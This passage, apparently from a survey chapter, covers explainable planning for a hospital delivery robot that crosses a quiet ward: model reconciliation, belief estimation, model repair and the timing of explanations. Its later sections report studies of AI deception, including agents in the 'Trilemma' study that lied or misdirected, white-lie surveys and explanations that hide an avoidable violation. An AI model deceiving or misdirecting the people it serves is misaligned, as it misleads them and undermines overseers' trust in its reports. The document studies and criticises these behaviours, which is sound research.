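The gap is very large, but the test exaggerates the benefit of dialogue. It had four multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The score of 0.30 suggests that the single explanation left people with plausible wrong answers. The test also covered four separate faults, including a low battery and an expired licence, and people who asked more questions had more chances to hear about them. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so the more curious ones ended up in the last row. The study still supports the claim that an explanation built on an assumed model can leave out most of what people need, and that follow-up questions can recover much of it.

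### Predicting surprise instead of beliefs

A robot could also learn from experience which explanations work, without modeling the person's beliefs. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that a model covering everything a person might believe would lead to concise explanations, and suggest using a learned predictor instead. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues built such a predictor for a warehouse robot that detours to an inspection station because its box is fragile.

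They showed people the robot's movements together with randomly chosen messages about how it works, and asked which steps seemed inexplicable. From the answers, a program learned to predict whether a person who has seen certain messages will find a given step inexplicable. The robot then chooses the set of messages that minimises

cost of the messages + α × number of steps still predicted to be inexplicable,

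where α sets how much the robot cares about leaving people puzzled.

The researchers collected data from 45 people and excluded seven who had found nothing odd before any explanation. On the remaining 38, the predictor had a cross-validation score of 0.935, where 1 is perfect. The smallest complete explanation included the facts that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. Unlike the formal methods, the predictor showed that the first fact could be left out, because people who heard the second worked out the first for themselves.

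That score depends on people being alike, because the method assumes that new users resemble earlier ones. All the participants had read the same briefing and passed a test on it. In a hospital, one nurse may know about the lift and the next may not, and a predictor trained on both can't identify which one is complaining. It also predicts only whether a step will seem odd. A nurse may understand that the robot drove through the ward because it was the shorter route and still believe that it could have avoided doing so. Predicting that belief would require training on the question "could the robot have kept the rule?"

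Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require the messages to be true. A robot that learns which statements stop people objecting could learn to tell nurses that the lift is broken when it isn't, so designers should restrict the messages to facts in the robot's model.

### How accurate belief estimates are

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, measured how well a program can track people's beliefs as they argue. The program gives each possible model a probability P(m) and revises it after every argument A. If the person considers the argument true with probability p(A), the new value is

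p(A) × P(m) / P(all models that fit A) if m fits A, and

(1 − p(A)) × P(m) / P(all models that don't fit A) otherwise.

Suppose the robot doesn't know at first what the nurse believes about the corridor and the lift. The nurse says the lift works and is 90% sure of it. The robot says the corridor is blocked, and the nurse thinks this is 70% likely.

| What the nurse may believe | At first | After the nurse's statement | After the robot's statement |
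|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor open, lift works | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Corridor open, lift out of order | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Corridor blocked, lift works | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Corridor blocked, lift out of order | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The nurse sees no violation-free plan only in the last row, where they think the courtyard is locked, so there is a 93% chance that they still see one. Unlike the methods of Sreedharan and colleagues, this calculation doesn't assume that the nurse believes whatever the robot says.

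In the study, 143 people discussed a fictional party venue with an AI assistant and ranked four views of it from most to least likely. The program's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the person's in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for simpler methods. With no ties, a correlation that high means that the two rankings were identical or differed by one swap of neighbours, which would happen 17% of the time with random rankings. The program had therefore learned something about people's beliefs, but its ranking was further off in almost half of the cases. It also had information that a robot would rarely get, because participants rated their trust in every argument and picked their replies from a list.

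*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) extends this work by adjusting the calculation to how each person expresses confidence. With 184 participants, the method's estimates improved as it learned from more rounds of conversation. The adjusted version significantly outperformed the unadjusted versions in rounds two to four, but not in round five. Applying the method to planning is still future work.

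Language models could estimate beliefs from ordinary conversation, without ratings or lists, as Besch and colleagues try to do. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on stories in which a character may not know that an object has moved. The best model predicted where the character would look in 74.5% of cases, compared with about 82.7% for people. The study did not test stronger proprietary models, and the beliefs of a character in a short story are easier to infer than those of a nurse the robot did not observe that morning.

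*BASIS* (2026) is a benchmark closer to the nurse's situation, because the mistaken belief is the user's own and the user doesn't state it. In one case, a user sees an error about a missing software module and asks for a fix that would not work because they are in the wrong environment. The benchmark scores the model's account of the user's belief separately from its solution, which is useful because a robot could mention the lift by luck while misunderstanding the complaint. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tests whether models can recall what someone believed before they changed their mind. A robot would need this ability if the nurse learned about the lift halfway through the conversation and later asked why the robot had not explained sooner.

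An estimate of someone's beliefs can also help a system mislead them. *BEDA* (2025) adds a belief estimator to a language model. In one example, the estimate becomes more accurate as the dialogue goes on, and the model uses it to give a deliberately vague answer that keeps the other player uncertain.

If a robot estimated the nurse's beliefs about the corridor, the lift and the ramp independently, with 74.5% accuracy for each, it would get all three right only 41% of the time. If it wrongly assumes the nurse knows the lift is broken, the nurse will still believe it violated the rule for no reason, whereas telling a nurse who already knows takes only one extra sentence. The robot should therefore state all three facts. If it had 41 facts to convey, it would need an estimate to decide where to start, and it should then ask the nurse whether they still see a way it could have stayed out of the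 ward.

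## When the robot's own model is wrong

When the robot asks whether the nurse still sees a way it could have stayed out of the ward, the nurse may correctly answer that the lift is running. Suppose an engineer repaired the lift an hour before the delivery, but the robot's data still listed it as out of order. The robot drove through the ward even though a violation-free plan with a cost of 5 was available.

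The methods for computing corrections cannot detect this mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's model need not match the truth and that the robot can explain only what it believes. They leave correcting the robot to a wider dialogue. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, also have the robot assume that its model is correct, reasoning that a robot that knew of an error would already have fixed it. They note, however, that an explanation may lead to an error report if the model is wrong.

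### Complete and false

Completeness depends on the nurse's corrected model, not on the actual building, so an explanation is complete if the nurse believes what the robot says about the corridor, the lift and the steps. But the nurse was right at first that the robot could have avoided the violation, and the robot has persuaded them otherwise.

The minimally monotonic explanation has the same weakness. It is guaranteed to stay valid only when the added facts come from the robot's model, so it fails when the nurse rides in the lift.

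Explaining at least shows the nurse which facts the robot relied on. In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati describe RADAR, a decision-support system that lets users act on such information. When RADAR explains a plan by listing model differences, the user can override any they think it has wrong. Bercher and colleagues caution that the user can be wrong too, so the user and the system may have to go back and forth over a fact.

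The nurse cannot correct a mistaken belief that the robot leaves out of its explanation. Suppose the corridor and the lift really are unusable, but builders have just put a ramp in the courtyard. The nurse knows about the ramp but thinks the gate is locked. The robot knows the gate is open but thinks there are only steps. Both therefore rule out the courtyard, although the robot could have crossed it at a cost of 6. The minimally complete explanation includes only the corridor and the lift, so the nurse would accept it and both would wrongly conclude that the violation was unavoidable. The minimally monotonic explanation also includes the steps, so the nurse could reply that there is a ramp.

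*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue for cases like this, in which neither the person nor the robot starts with all the relevant information. It begins when the person interrupts, or when the robot sees them do something it did not expect. A language model identifies which side lacks information and which facts are missing. The robot then states what it has changed in its own model, or tells the person the missing fact, and asks them to restate what it said.

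Their dialogue ends once each side can predict the other's plan closely enough. In the courtyard case it would end too early, because a nurse who has accepted the short explanation already predicts that the robot will go through the ward. The nurse and the robot would have to compare their facts as well as their plans.

Moorman and colleagues plan to test the dialogue with people who host a dinner party with a robot. Each side will start with a correct but incomplete list of facts, and the combined list will count as the truth. Combining lists would solve the courtyard problem, since the robot's list lacks the ramp and the nurse's lacks the open gate. But the nurse also believes that the corridor is open when it is blocked. The combined list would include this false belief, so somebody has to decide whom to believe when one side is wrong.

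### An assistive robot that accepts corrections

Besch and colleagues built a system that lets the user overrule the robot, and tried it on a real robot, a wheelchair with an arm designed for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to help complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it doesn't offer an action the user expects, the user can ask why.

The robot has a fixed database of the kinds of object it knows, a list of the objects it has currently located, and a record of which actions are available and which have an unmet precondition. A language model picks out the object and the action in the user's question and searches this data in four steps:

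1. Look for the object in the database. If it is missing, the robot does not know this kind of object.
2. Look for the action among the available ones. If it is there, the robot can do it after all.
3. Look for the object among those the robot has located. If it is missing, the robot has not seen it.
4. Look for the action among those with an unmet precondition. If it is there, the robot names the precondition. If not, the robot has never learned the action.

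The search can therefore end in five ways, and Besch and colleagues treat each as a different type of divergence between the user's model and the robot's.

| Result | Example | Can the user correct the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown kind of object | Grasping a toy pineapple | No |
| No real disagreement | Grasping an apple, which the robot can do | Only if the robot has overlooked an object |
| Object not located | Grasping a purple mug | Yes |
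| Unmet precondition | Pouring from a thermos that the robot does not register as grasped | Yes |
| Action never learned | Cutting an apple | No |

Teaching the robot a new skill or a new kind of object often takes an expert, so the system does not attempt it. When the robot says a precondition is unmet, however, the user can contradict it. If they say "But the microwave is open!", the system overwrites its entry for the microwave.

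When an object is missing, a model that can interpret images searches the camera picture for it and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If the model finds no match, or moving doesn't help, the system adds the object anyway and prompts the user to steer the gripper towards it, which gives the robot a position for the object.

In a pilot with the real robot, the researchers gave the commands themselves, and the robot answered every question correctly. After they corrected it about a green cup and a thermos, it offered and completed the two grasps it had previously withheld. They then tested the system on a simulated copy of the robot, using 40 recorded situations, each run three times.

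| Task | Situations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 79% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual names | 11 | 92% |
| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78% |

A model that saw the camera picture but none of the robot's data did considerably worse on all three tasks, so common sense could not replace knowledge of the robot's beliefs. Most of the failures with preconditions came from odd names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adjectives also caused errors. In an early trial, the model concluded that a "greenish mug" was present because there was a green apple. Besch and colleagues suspect that the bad movement suggestions came from poor spatial reasoning in the small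 model they used. One of the researchers and that same model graded the answers and agreed closely, but neither was an independent judge.

If the nurse asked why the robot couldn't take the lift, this system would get to step 4 and name the precondition "the lift works". The nurse could reply that the lift does work, and the system would change its entry. It would not work out what follows from the change, because it explains one action at a time and does not compare whole plans. The robot would have to plan again to discover that it could have avoided the ward.

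The experiments involved no norms, and Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study. They also did not measure how often a user's correction made the robot's data more accurate, which matters most when the user and the robot disagree about the lift.

### Repairing a model from plans that work

The nurse might have better evidence than their own word, such as an identical robot having taken the lift to the same patient that morning. The lift plan would then be known to work, even though the robot's model rejects it. Research on model repair deals with such contradictions, mostly to help designers find errors in planning models, but has not covered accusations of breaking a norm.

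In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher look for the smallest set of changes to a model's actions that makes a known plan work. Their program runs the plan until an action fails because one of its preconditions is false. It then lists every change that could prevent the failure: dropping the precondition, having an earlier action make it true, or stopping an earlier action from making it false. It chooses among these changes using hitting sets, as Vasileiou and colleagues did for explanations.

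The program is fast enough for a conversation. Given one plan at a time, it repaired all but one of 5,460 faulty models in under half a second each. But only 73% of its changes undid an error the researchers had planted. The others made the plan work by altering something else.

The program would make this mistake with the hospital lift. The plan's only action fails because its precondition, "the lift works", is false. The program can change only actions, so it would drop that precondition, and the model would then allow the robot to ride in a broken lift. To correct a temporary fault, a program has to change the starting situation, as Göbelbecker and colleagues do when they compute excuses.

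Examples of failure can expose a bad repair. In *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025), the program also receives plans known to fail and the action at which each one fails. Suppose the robot had a record of trying the lift on a day when it really was out of order. No change to the actions could then fit both that failure and the successful ride, so the fault must lie in the robot's facts about the building.

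On 15 standard planning problems with random errors, adding failed plans raised the average share of errors found from 26% to 44%. The average share of changes that were correct barely changed, at 67% compared with 70%. The benefit was clearest on three models with errors typical of robot arms, such as not accounting for another object that may be in the gripper's way. The new program found every error in these models, while the old one found none in two of them because those two were too permissive and still accepted every plan that works.

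Lin's programs treat the name of a fact as an arbitrary label, whereas a language model can guess from the words "take lift" that the lift has to work. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, compared language models with the 2025 program on 12 faulty planning models. The score combines the share of changes that were correct with the share of errors found, where 1 is perfect. The best language model scored 0.87 and the program scored 0.49.

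However, the models repaired by that language model passed only 82% of the tests on average. Each test checks whether a known plan works or fails as it should. The program passes all of them by design. The highest pass rate for any language model that saw the test plans was 92%. A sensible arrangement would be to have a language model propose a repair and a plan validator test it.

A nurse may say only that "there must have been some way round", without supplying a plan. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, cover this case with a constraint that requires some plan with a certain pattern to exist, such as one that never enters the ward. They prove that deciding whether a given number of changes to the model is enough to satisfy the constraint is NP-complete if the plan's length is limited. Without a limit, it is PSPACE-complete, the same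 class as planning itself.

This kind of repair identifies what would have to be true for the nurse to be right, but does not show that it is true. If the program is allowed to change facts about the building, the smallest repairs in the hospital example are the robot's three acceptable excuses: a clear corridor, a working lift or a ramp in the courtyard. The nurse may be pointing out that one of these was available, so the robot should check each one.

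### How much the nurse's word should count

How far the robot should trust the nurse depends on how sure it was to begin with and how reliable the nurse is. The following numbers are only an illustration. The robot is certain about the corridor and the courtyard, but only 70% sure that the lift is broken. The nurse says that it works. They would say this 90% of the time if it did work and 20% of the time if it did not, perhaps because they had not heard about the fault. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the lift is broken falls to

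(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 34%.

Suppose that going to the lift to check adds 2 to the cost of whatever the robot does next. If the lift works, the total is 5 + 2 = 7. If it is broken, the robot has to go through the ward after all, for a total of 104 + 2 = 106. On average, trying the lift first costs

0.66 × 7 + 0.34 × 106 ≈ 41,

compared with 104 for going straight through the ward.

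| What the robot has heard | Chance the lift is broken | Average cost of trying the lift first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 76 |
| The nurse says it works | 34% | 41 |
| Two nurses independently say it works | 10% | 17 |
| The nurse says it is broken | 95% | 101 |

All four averages are below 104. The robot should therefore have tried the lift before anyone complained, and it should have done so even if the nurse had agreed that the lift was broken. If p is the chance that the lift is broken, checking pays whenever

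7(1 − p) + 106p < 104,

which means whenever p is below about 98%.

A typical planning model doesn't represent confidence, so it records the lift as "out of order" whether the robot is 70% or 99.9% sure. This does little harm when a mistake only makes the route a bit longer. Without the norm, the ward route has a cost of 4 and the lift route a cost of 5 even when the lift works, so the robot would not need to know whether it works. The norm makes the same uncertainty matter much more. With a penalty of 1,000 for a violation, the robot would have to be 99.8% sure the lift was out of order before it skipped the check, and under strict priority any chance of avoiding the violation would justify checking.

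An urgent delivery could reverse the decision. If the check added 30 instead of 2, a robot that was 70% sure the lift wasn't working would do better to go straight through the ward. After the nurse said that the lift works, the robot should check it even if doing so adds 30.

The figure for two nurses is correct only if each has independent evidence. If both had read the same notice, the second nurse's statement would leave the chance that the lift is broken at 34%.

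### Giving way to the wrong person

The system of Besch and colleagues overwrites a precondition based only on what the user says, which amounts to moving from 70% to 0% instead of to 34%. This is easier to defend for their robot than for one in a hospital, because their user sits beside the arm, can see the microwave and guides every action. In a hospital, the same rule would let any visitor change the robot's model of the building.

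Some false reports do much more harm than others. If someone wrongly says that a broken lift is working, the robot goes to check and then goes through the ward, at a total cost of 106 instead of 104. If the corridor is blocked and someone wrongly says that a working lift is broken, a robot that believes them goes through the ward at a cost of 104 instead of taking the lift at a cost of 5. A single false statement from a prankster, or from a visitor who has misread a notice, could therefore make the robot violate the norm.

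The calculation protects against this. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the lift works, and somebody as reliable as the nurse says it is broken. The chance that the lift is broken rises from 5% to about 30%, which is far below 98%, so the robot should still go and check the lift. If it simply recorded the lift as broken, it would drive into the ward.

The method also works when the person is dishonest. If someone would say "the lift works" whether or not it does, their statement is not evidence, and the chance that the lift is broken stays at 70%. Checking is still worthwhile at 70%, and the robot doesn't have to decide whether the person is lying.

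Some claims are dangerous to test by acting on them. If the nurse says that the courtyard has a ramp, the robot should look from the gate with its camera before it drives anywhere near the steps, and update its beliefs based on what it sees. Besch and colleagues give the user's word priority even when the camera check finds no match. A failed match is still some evidence that the object isn't there, though it is weak, since the suggestions based on the camera picture were wrong in 22% of their tests.

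These corrections should be limited to facts. The dialogue system of Kasenberg and colleagues also lets users remove norms, which is useful for exploring how the system behaves. But on a hospital ward, anyone who could remove the quiet-ward norm could stop the robot's action from counting as a violation.

### After the robot finds its mistake

If the robot goes to the lift and finds it running, it still has to find out, perhaps from the maintenance log, whether the lift was running at the time of the delivery. If the engineer finished the repair between the delivery and the check, the robot could not have avoided the violation, and it only needs to tell the nurse that the lift is back in service.

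If the lift was already running, the robot corrects its entry and plans again. If it is still on its way, it can change its route. If it has already delivered the medicine, the new plan shows whether the violation was avoidable, which depends on the fact it had wrong:

| The truth, where the robot had it wrong | Best plan after the correction | Was the violation avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor was open | Corridor (3) | Yes |
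| The lift was working | Lift (5) | Yes |
| The courtyard had a ramp | Courtyard (6) | Yes |
| The courtyard gate was locked | Ward (104) | No |
| The storeroom light was on | Ward (104) | No |

The robot also has to withdraw what it told the nurse, but nothing in model reconciliation prompts it to do so. If the nurse accepted the explanation, their model contains no violation-free plan and the drive through the ward looks like the best option, so the explanation still passes the test for completeness. A designer therefore has to add a separate rule that the robot records which facts it gave to whom and, when a fact proves false, tells everyone who heard it.

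The robot should withdraw only the false fact, because the corridor is still blocked and the courtyard still has steps. A nurse who heard only "my explanation was wrong" might send a patient's bed down the corridor.

The robot should then admit that the violation was avoidable. If it says only "the lift is working", the nurse has to work out what that implies. It could say, "The lift was working, so I could have stayed out of the ward. My information was out of date, and I should have checked." The last admission is right for a robot that was 70% sure the lift was out of order. For a robot that was 99% sure, trying the lift first had an expected cost of 105, slightly more than going through the ward, so it could truthfully say that its information was wrong and leave out "I should have checked."

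Correcting one entry may not prevent the next violation. If staff tell the robot when the lift breaks down but not when it is running again, the robot will keep driving through the ward after every repair. It should therefore record which fact was wrong, where it came from, how old it was and how the error was found, so that a technician can fix the source. It should also save the plan that used the lift successfully. Lin and colleagues compare known plans to programmers' test cases. If a later change to the model rules out the lift again, testing the model against this plan would reveal the error before the next delivery.

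## Choosing when to explain and what to leave out

Once the robot has worked out which corrections the nurse needs, it may be able to skip the explanation by acting as the nurse expects. If it can't, it has to choose when to speak, in what order to give the facts, and which of the nurse's other mistakes to leave uncorrected.

### Acting as the person expects

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, define an explicable plan by two conditions. The robot must be able to carry it out, and its cost in the human's model must be close to the lowest cost there:

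C(π, M_H) ≈ C*(M_H).

With the corridor blocked, the plan the nurse expects fails the first condition. The same will happen whenever a robot plans well and still has to violate a norm, because the robot has no violation-free plan in its model and so cannot carry out one that someone expects.

The 2019 paper also covers mixed cases, in which the robot adapts its plan somewhat and explains the rest. The planner chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E together. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the human's model after the corrections. Among the pairs that qualify, the planner picks the one that minimises

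|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is the extra cost to the robot of departing from its best plan. The designer sets α, the number of additional corrections the robot would give to save one unit of cost.

In one example, a rescue robot has to photograph part of a collapsed building, and its commander expects it to take a path that rubble has blocked. The plan closest to the commander's expectations is to clear some other rubble and take a fairly similar route, but the robot still has to correct the commander's belief that the expected path is open. A quicker route goes through openings that the collapse created, but it requires two more corrections in addition to that one. A low α favours the first plan and a high α favours the second.

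With α at 0, the planner picks the plan that needs the shortest explanation, regardless of the plan's cost. In a study with people, plans that matched their expectations had much higher costs than the robot's best plans. With a high enough α, the planner picks the robot's best plan and the smallest explanation for it. An approximate version of the planner took between 53 seconds and an hour and a half on test problems with ten model differences. The robot does this work before it acts, so people don't have to wait for it when they ask a question.

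In the hospital, α makes no difference, because only the ward plan works. On another map, a low α could cause a violation. Suppose the robot knows that the courtyard now has a ramp. The nurse knows that the corridor and the lift are unusable but thinks the courtyard gate is locked, and so expects the robot to use the ward.

| Plan | Corrections needed | Extra cost to the robot | Total to minimise |
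|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard (6) | 1 (the gate is open) | 0 | 1 |
| Ward (104) | 0 | 98 | 98α |

If α is below 1/98, the robot drives through the ward to avoid giving a one-sentence explanation. The nurse won't complain, because they see no alternative. A designer who uses this method with norms should first rule out every plan with an avoidable violation, then let the planner weigh plan cost against explanation among the rest.

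### Before the ward or after it

If the robot explains itself before it enters the ward, the nurse can object, which may prevent the violation. We can calculate how much this can be worth in the earlier example, where the robot is 70% sure the lift is broken and checking would add 30 to its cost. Its best option is then to go straight through the ward, at a cost of 104.

Suppose it first gives its reasons to the nurse, who is as reliable a witness as before. The robot will hear that the lift works 41% of the time. It should then check the lift, and its average cost falls to about 69. Otherwise it uses the ward as planned. The overall average is

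0.41 × 69 + 0.59 × 104 ≈ 90,

so the conversation is worth having if it adds less than about 14 to the cost. After the delivery, the same answer from the nurse can improve only the next one.

An explanation given afterwards can leave out what the nurse can infer from having seen what happened. They can infer that the ward doors were open and that the robot fits between the beds. If they trust the robot's planning, they can also infer that something in its data ruled out the other routes. But they cannot infer what that was or whether the data was right, which are the facts in dispute.

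The robot could let its actions supply some of the explanations. If it drove to the lift, pressed the button and the lift didn't come, a nurse watching would need no explanation about the lift. The 2019 paper on balancing the two approaches leaves this kind of communication to later work.

### Explaining in instalments

The robot can also spread its explanation over the journey. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a voice assistant whose user is out of coffee beans and has an early meeting and a broken car. The assistant mentions the beans when he wants coffee and the car when he needs a taxi, instead of listing all the changes when he wakes up.

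They propose three rules for deciding what the robot must explain before each step:

- **Plan so far.** The plan that the person expects must match the robot's up to this point, and later corrections must not undo the match.
- **Next action.** Only the robot's next action must match. This suits people who are too busy to look back.
- **Any best plan.** If the person's model contains several equally good plans, it is enough that one of them begins as the robot's does.

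On ten standard problems, the instalments averaged 1 to 1.7 corrections each, while a minimally complete explanation given all at once had 3 to 6. Under the first two rules, the instalments together usually contained at least as many corrections as the single explanation, but under the third they contained fewer.

In one study, researchers recruited 150 people to supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The briefing left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera. Participants had to say which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable. The researchers had inserted two questionable actions at random. The results cover the 94 people who spotted both.

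| How the rover explained itself | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| In instalments at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |
| Plan so far | 86% | 5.3 |
| Next action | 85% | 5.3 |
| Any best plan | 87% | 4.9 |

With timed instalments, participants questioned fewer sound actions and reported a lower workload. The second row shows that splitting up an explanation made things worse when the parts came at the wrong moments. The three rules did about equally well.

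The rover broke no norms, and these rules don't include the deadline that a norm imposes. On a more detailed map, the hospital robot could mention the corridor when turning away from it and the lift when passing its doors. But it has to finish explaining before it reaches the ward, because a nurse who hears about the steps only when the robot is among the beds can no longer prevent anything.

### Which fact first

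The order of the facts can matter too. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two friends planning a shopping trip. One says her car is ready and the rain will stop soon, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday.

The researchers suspected that people revise their plan after every new fact instead of waiting until the explanation ends. They treat the effort of understanding an explanation as a sum over its corrections, ρ(M₀, M₁) + ρ(M₁, M₂) + …, where Mᵢ is the person's model after i corrections. Each term is a weighted combination of features, including how much the person's best plan changes at that step. A program learns the weights from the order in which people present information when they explain things themselves.

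In the first study, participants told someone trapped in a damaged office building about fires, blocked doors and other changes. The program's order matched 23 of 27 explanations that were not in its training data. In the second study, people had to find a safe way out of a damaged nuclear plant while hearing about one danger at a time.

| Order of the dangers | Correct plans | Workload score (lower is better) |
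|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 42 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52 |
| By distance from the starting point | 8 of 12 | 58 |

The difference in workload was statistically significant. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because there was one failure with the learned order and seven with the random one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

If every change of plan takes effort, the robot should tell the nurse about the lift before the corridor. The nurse then goes on expecting the robot to use the corridor until they hear that it is blocked, and changes plan only once. If they heard about the corridor first, their best plan would switch to the lift and then, after the next fact, to the ward. Starting with the lift also answers the question "why not the lift?" straight away.

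### What the robot can leave out

If the robot explains only the corridor, the lift and the steps, the nurse will still be wrong about the gate and the storeroom light. A designer can judge whether an omission is acceptable by asking if the nurse's verdict would change once the nurse knew every fact in the robot's model.

| What the robot does | Example | With all the robot's facts, the nurse would think the violation was |
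|---|---|---|
| Harmless omission | It doesn't mention the storeroom light | Still unavoidable |
| Omission that hides an avoidable violation | It doesn't mention a usable detour | Avoidable |
| False statement | It says the lift is out of order when its data lists the lift as working | Avoidable |

The second row is the hardest to detect. Suppose that, on the map where the drive around the grounds totals 110, the nurse thinks the road is closed. A robot with a penalty of 100 chooses the ward, which totals 104. It then truthfully tells the nurse about the corridor, the lift and the steps but doesn't mention the drive, so the nurse concludes that the robot had no choice.

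This explanation even passes the formal tests of completeness and monotonicity, because the route through the ward would still score better than the drive if the nurse later learned that the road is open. The robot can find the omission only by treating the norm as a hard constraint and searching its own model for a plan that doesn't violate it, which it should do before it answers. If it finds the drive, it should say, "I could have stayed out of the ward by driving around the grounds, but I judged the detour too long."

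The formal tests do catch a robot that planned badly. Suppose the robot's data lists the lift as working, but it went through the ward anyway, and the nurse thinks the lift is broken. "The corridor is blocked" is then a complete explanation, because the nurse sees no other route. But neither this explanation nor any other can be monotonic, because a nurse who has the robot's whole model will see that the lift was better. So if a robot searches for a monotonic explanation and finds none, it has found an error in its own planning.

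### When robots may lie

Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a planner could give deliberately false explanations if its corrections to the person's model didn't have to agree with the robot's own model. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) also describes moving the person towards a model other than the robot's own, and gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily. Sreedharan and colleagues also cover planners that mislead on purpose, but these planners target adversaries. Some leave an observer unsure which of several goals the robot has, while others make a false goal look the most likely.

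A lie can be tempting because it is shorter than the truth. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people about a search of a building after an earthquake. One teammate takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places, and the other, who has an old map, asks why. A truthful explanation has to list every blockage, but the false statement that a certain door is blocked would be enough to justify the route.

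One group of participants judged a case in which a human misled another human, a second judged one in which a robot misled a human, and a third judged one in which a human misled a robot. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "It is fine to provide this untrue information", which also gave the benefit as a reason.

- Most people leaned towards accepting the white lie. Support was strongest when the listener was a robot, at about 60%.
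- When the teammate was likely to find out, this support disappeared, except where the teammate was a robot.
- Across all the scenarios, people split into a camp for misleading a teammate and a camp against it. They judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.
- A true summary did better than the lie. More than half accepted the statement that two parts of the building did not connect on the upper side, and only 15% opposed it when both teammates were human, even though the speaker had not reasoned that way when planning.

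*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the public is positive about lying for the greater good, at least in the abstract. That conclusion doesn't extend to the nurse. The lie in the survey saves time for a team whose plan was sound, and the question assumes the lie is beneficial, whereas a robot that lies about a broken rule protects itself from blame. In their comparison with doctors and patients, Chakraborti and Kambhampati explicitly exclude lies that conceal mistakes. A nurse is also likely to discover the lie just by riding in the lift, and participants withdrew their support when the lie was discovered.

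The hospital robot can also give a true summary, such as "No other route to the east wing was usable." This is as short as a lie would be, and the robot can add the three facts if the nurse wants them.

The robot may have a good reason to withhold a fact. Suppose the lift is closed because of a confidential incident involving a patient. *Truthful AI* (2021), which considers standards of honesty for AI systems, points out that a system can decline to comment instead of lying. It has to do this consistently, or the refusal itself will give something away. The robot could tell the nurse that the lift is closed, which is the fact they need, and that it never discusses the reasons for closures.

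### True reasons that mislead

A planner can explain a plan using the data that produced it, but a language model's justification for a choice need not reflect how it made that choice. In *Trilemma* (2026), Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi had AI agents assign work for a simulated company. Two employees had privately told colleagues that they would not work with a man who had harassed them. Their agents had instructions to keep such information confidential, but another agent kept asking for the reasons behind their preferences.

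Of the 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the pairing. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that the employee was especially well suited to another task. Another 66 made no false claims but misdirected by presenting a true consideration as though it were their reason. The other 28 did neither. Instructing the agents never to lie on the employee's behalf barely changed the number of false claims.

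The agents were protecting a confidence rather than excusing a violation, and the researchers designed the scenario to leave them no easy way out. The results still matter to a designer who uses a language model to word a robot's explanations. Checking each statement against the robot's data would catch false claims but miss misdirection, which was more common. The robot that mentions three closed routes and omits the drive around the grounds would pass this check. The designer therefore also has to compare what the nurse will conclude with what the robot found when it searched for a violation-free plan.

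### Goals the robot was built to serve

An explanation can be true and complete about the robot and still leave out why someone built or placed it that way. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) extends model reconciliation to the designer's goals. In its example, an operator chooses a route for a robot. The designer wants the robot to pass some advertisements, so the designer has made it wide, turned it to face left and placed boxes that narrow the direct path. "The robot is too wide for the gap" correctly explains the recommended route but not why there is a gap.

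Their explanation has three parts:

1. Corrections that make the robot's plan optimal in the human's model, as in ordinary model reconciliation.
2. Any further corrections needed to show that every optimal plan in this environment achieves the designer's goal.
3. A change to something under the designer's control that would have allowed an optimal plan that does not achieve it.

The program minimises the total length of all three parts. The first two always exist, but the third may not, for example if the designer's goal was already satisfied at the start. On 20 standard problems, finding the full explanation took between 8 and 76 seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for an ordinary minimally complete explanation. The program also needs a guess at the designer's goal. Caglar and colleagues expect users or outsiders to run it, because a designer with something to hide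 would not do so.

They tested such explanations on 120 people, in three groups of 40. Each participant helped six robots reach a flag and could accept the recommended route, which passed advertisements, or choose another. Pay was fixed, so the extra seconds spent on advertisements lowered a participant's hourly earnings. In half of the scenarios, the robot could not complete one of the alternative routes.

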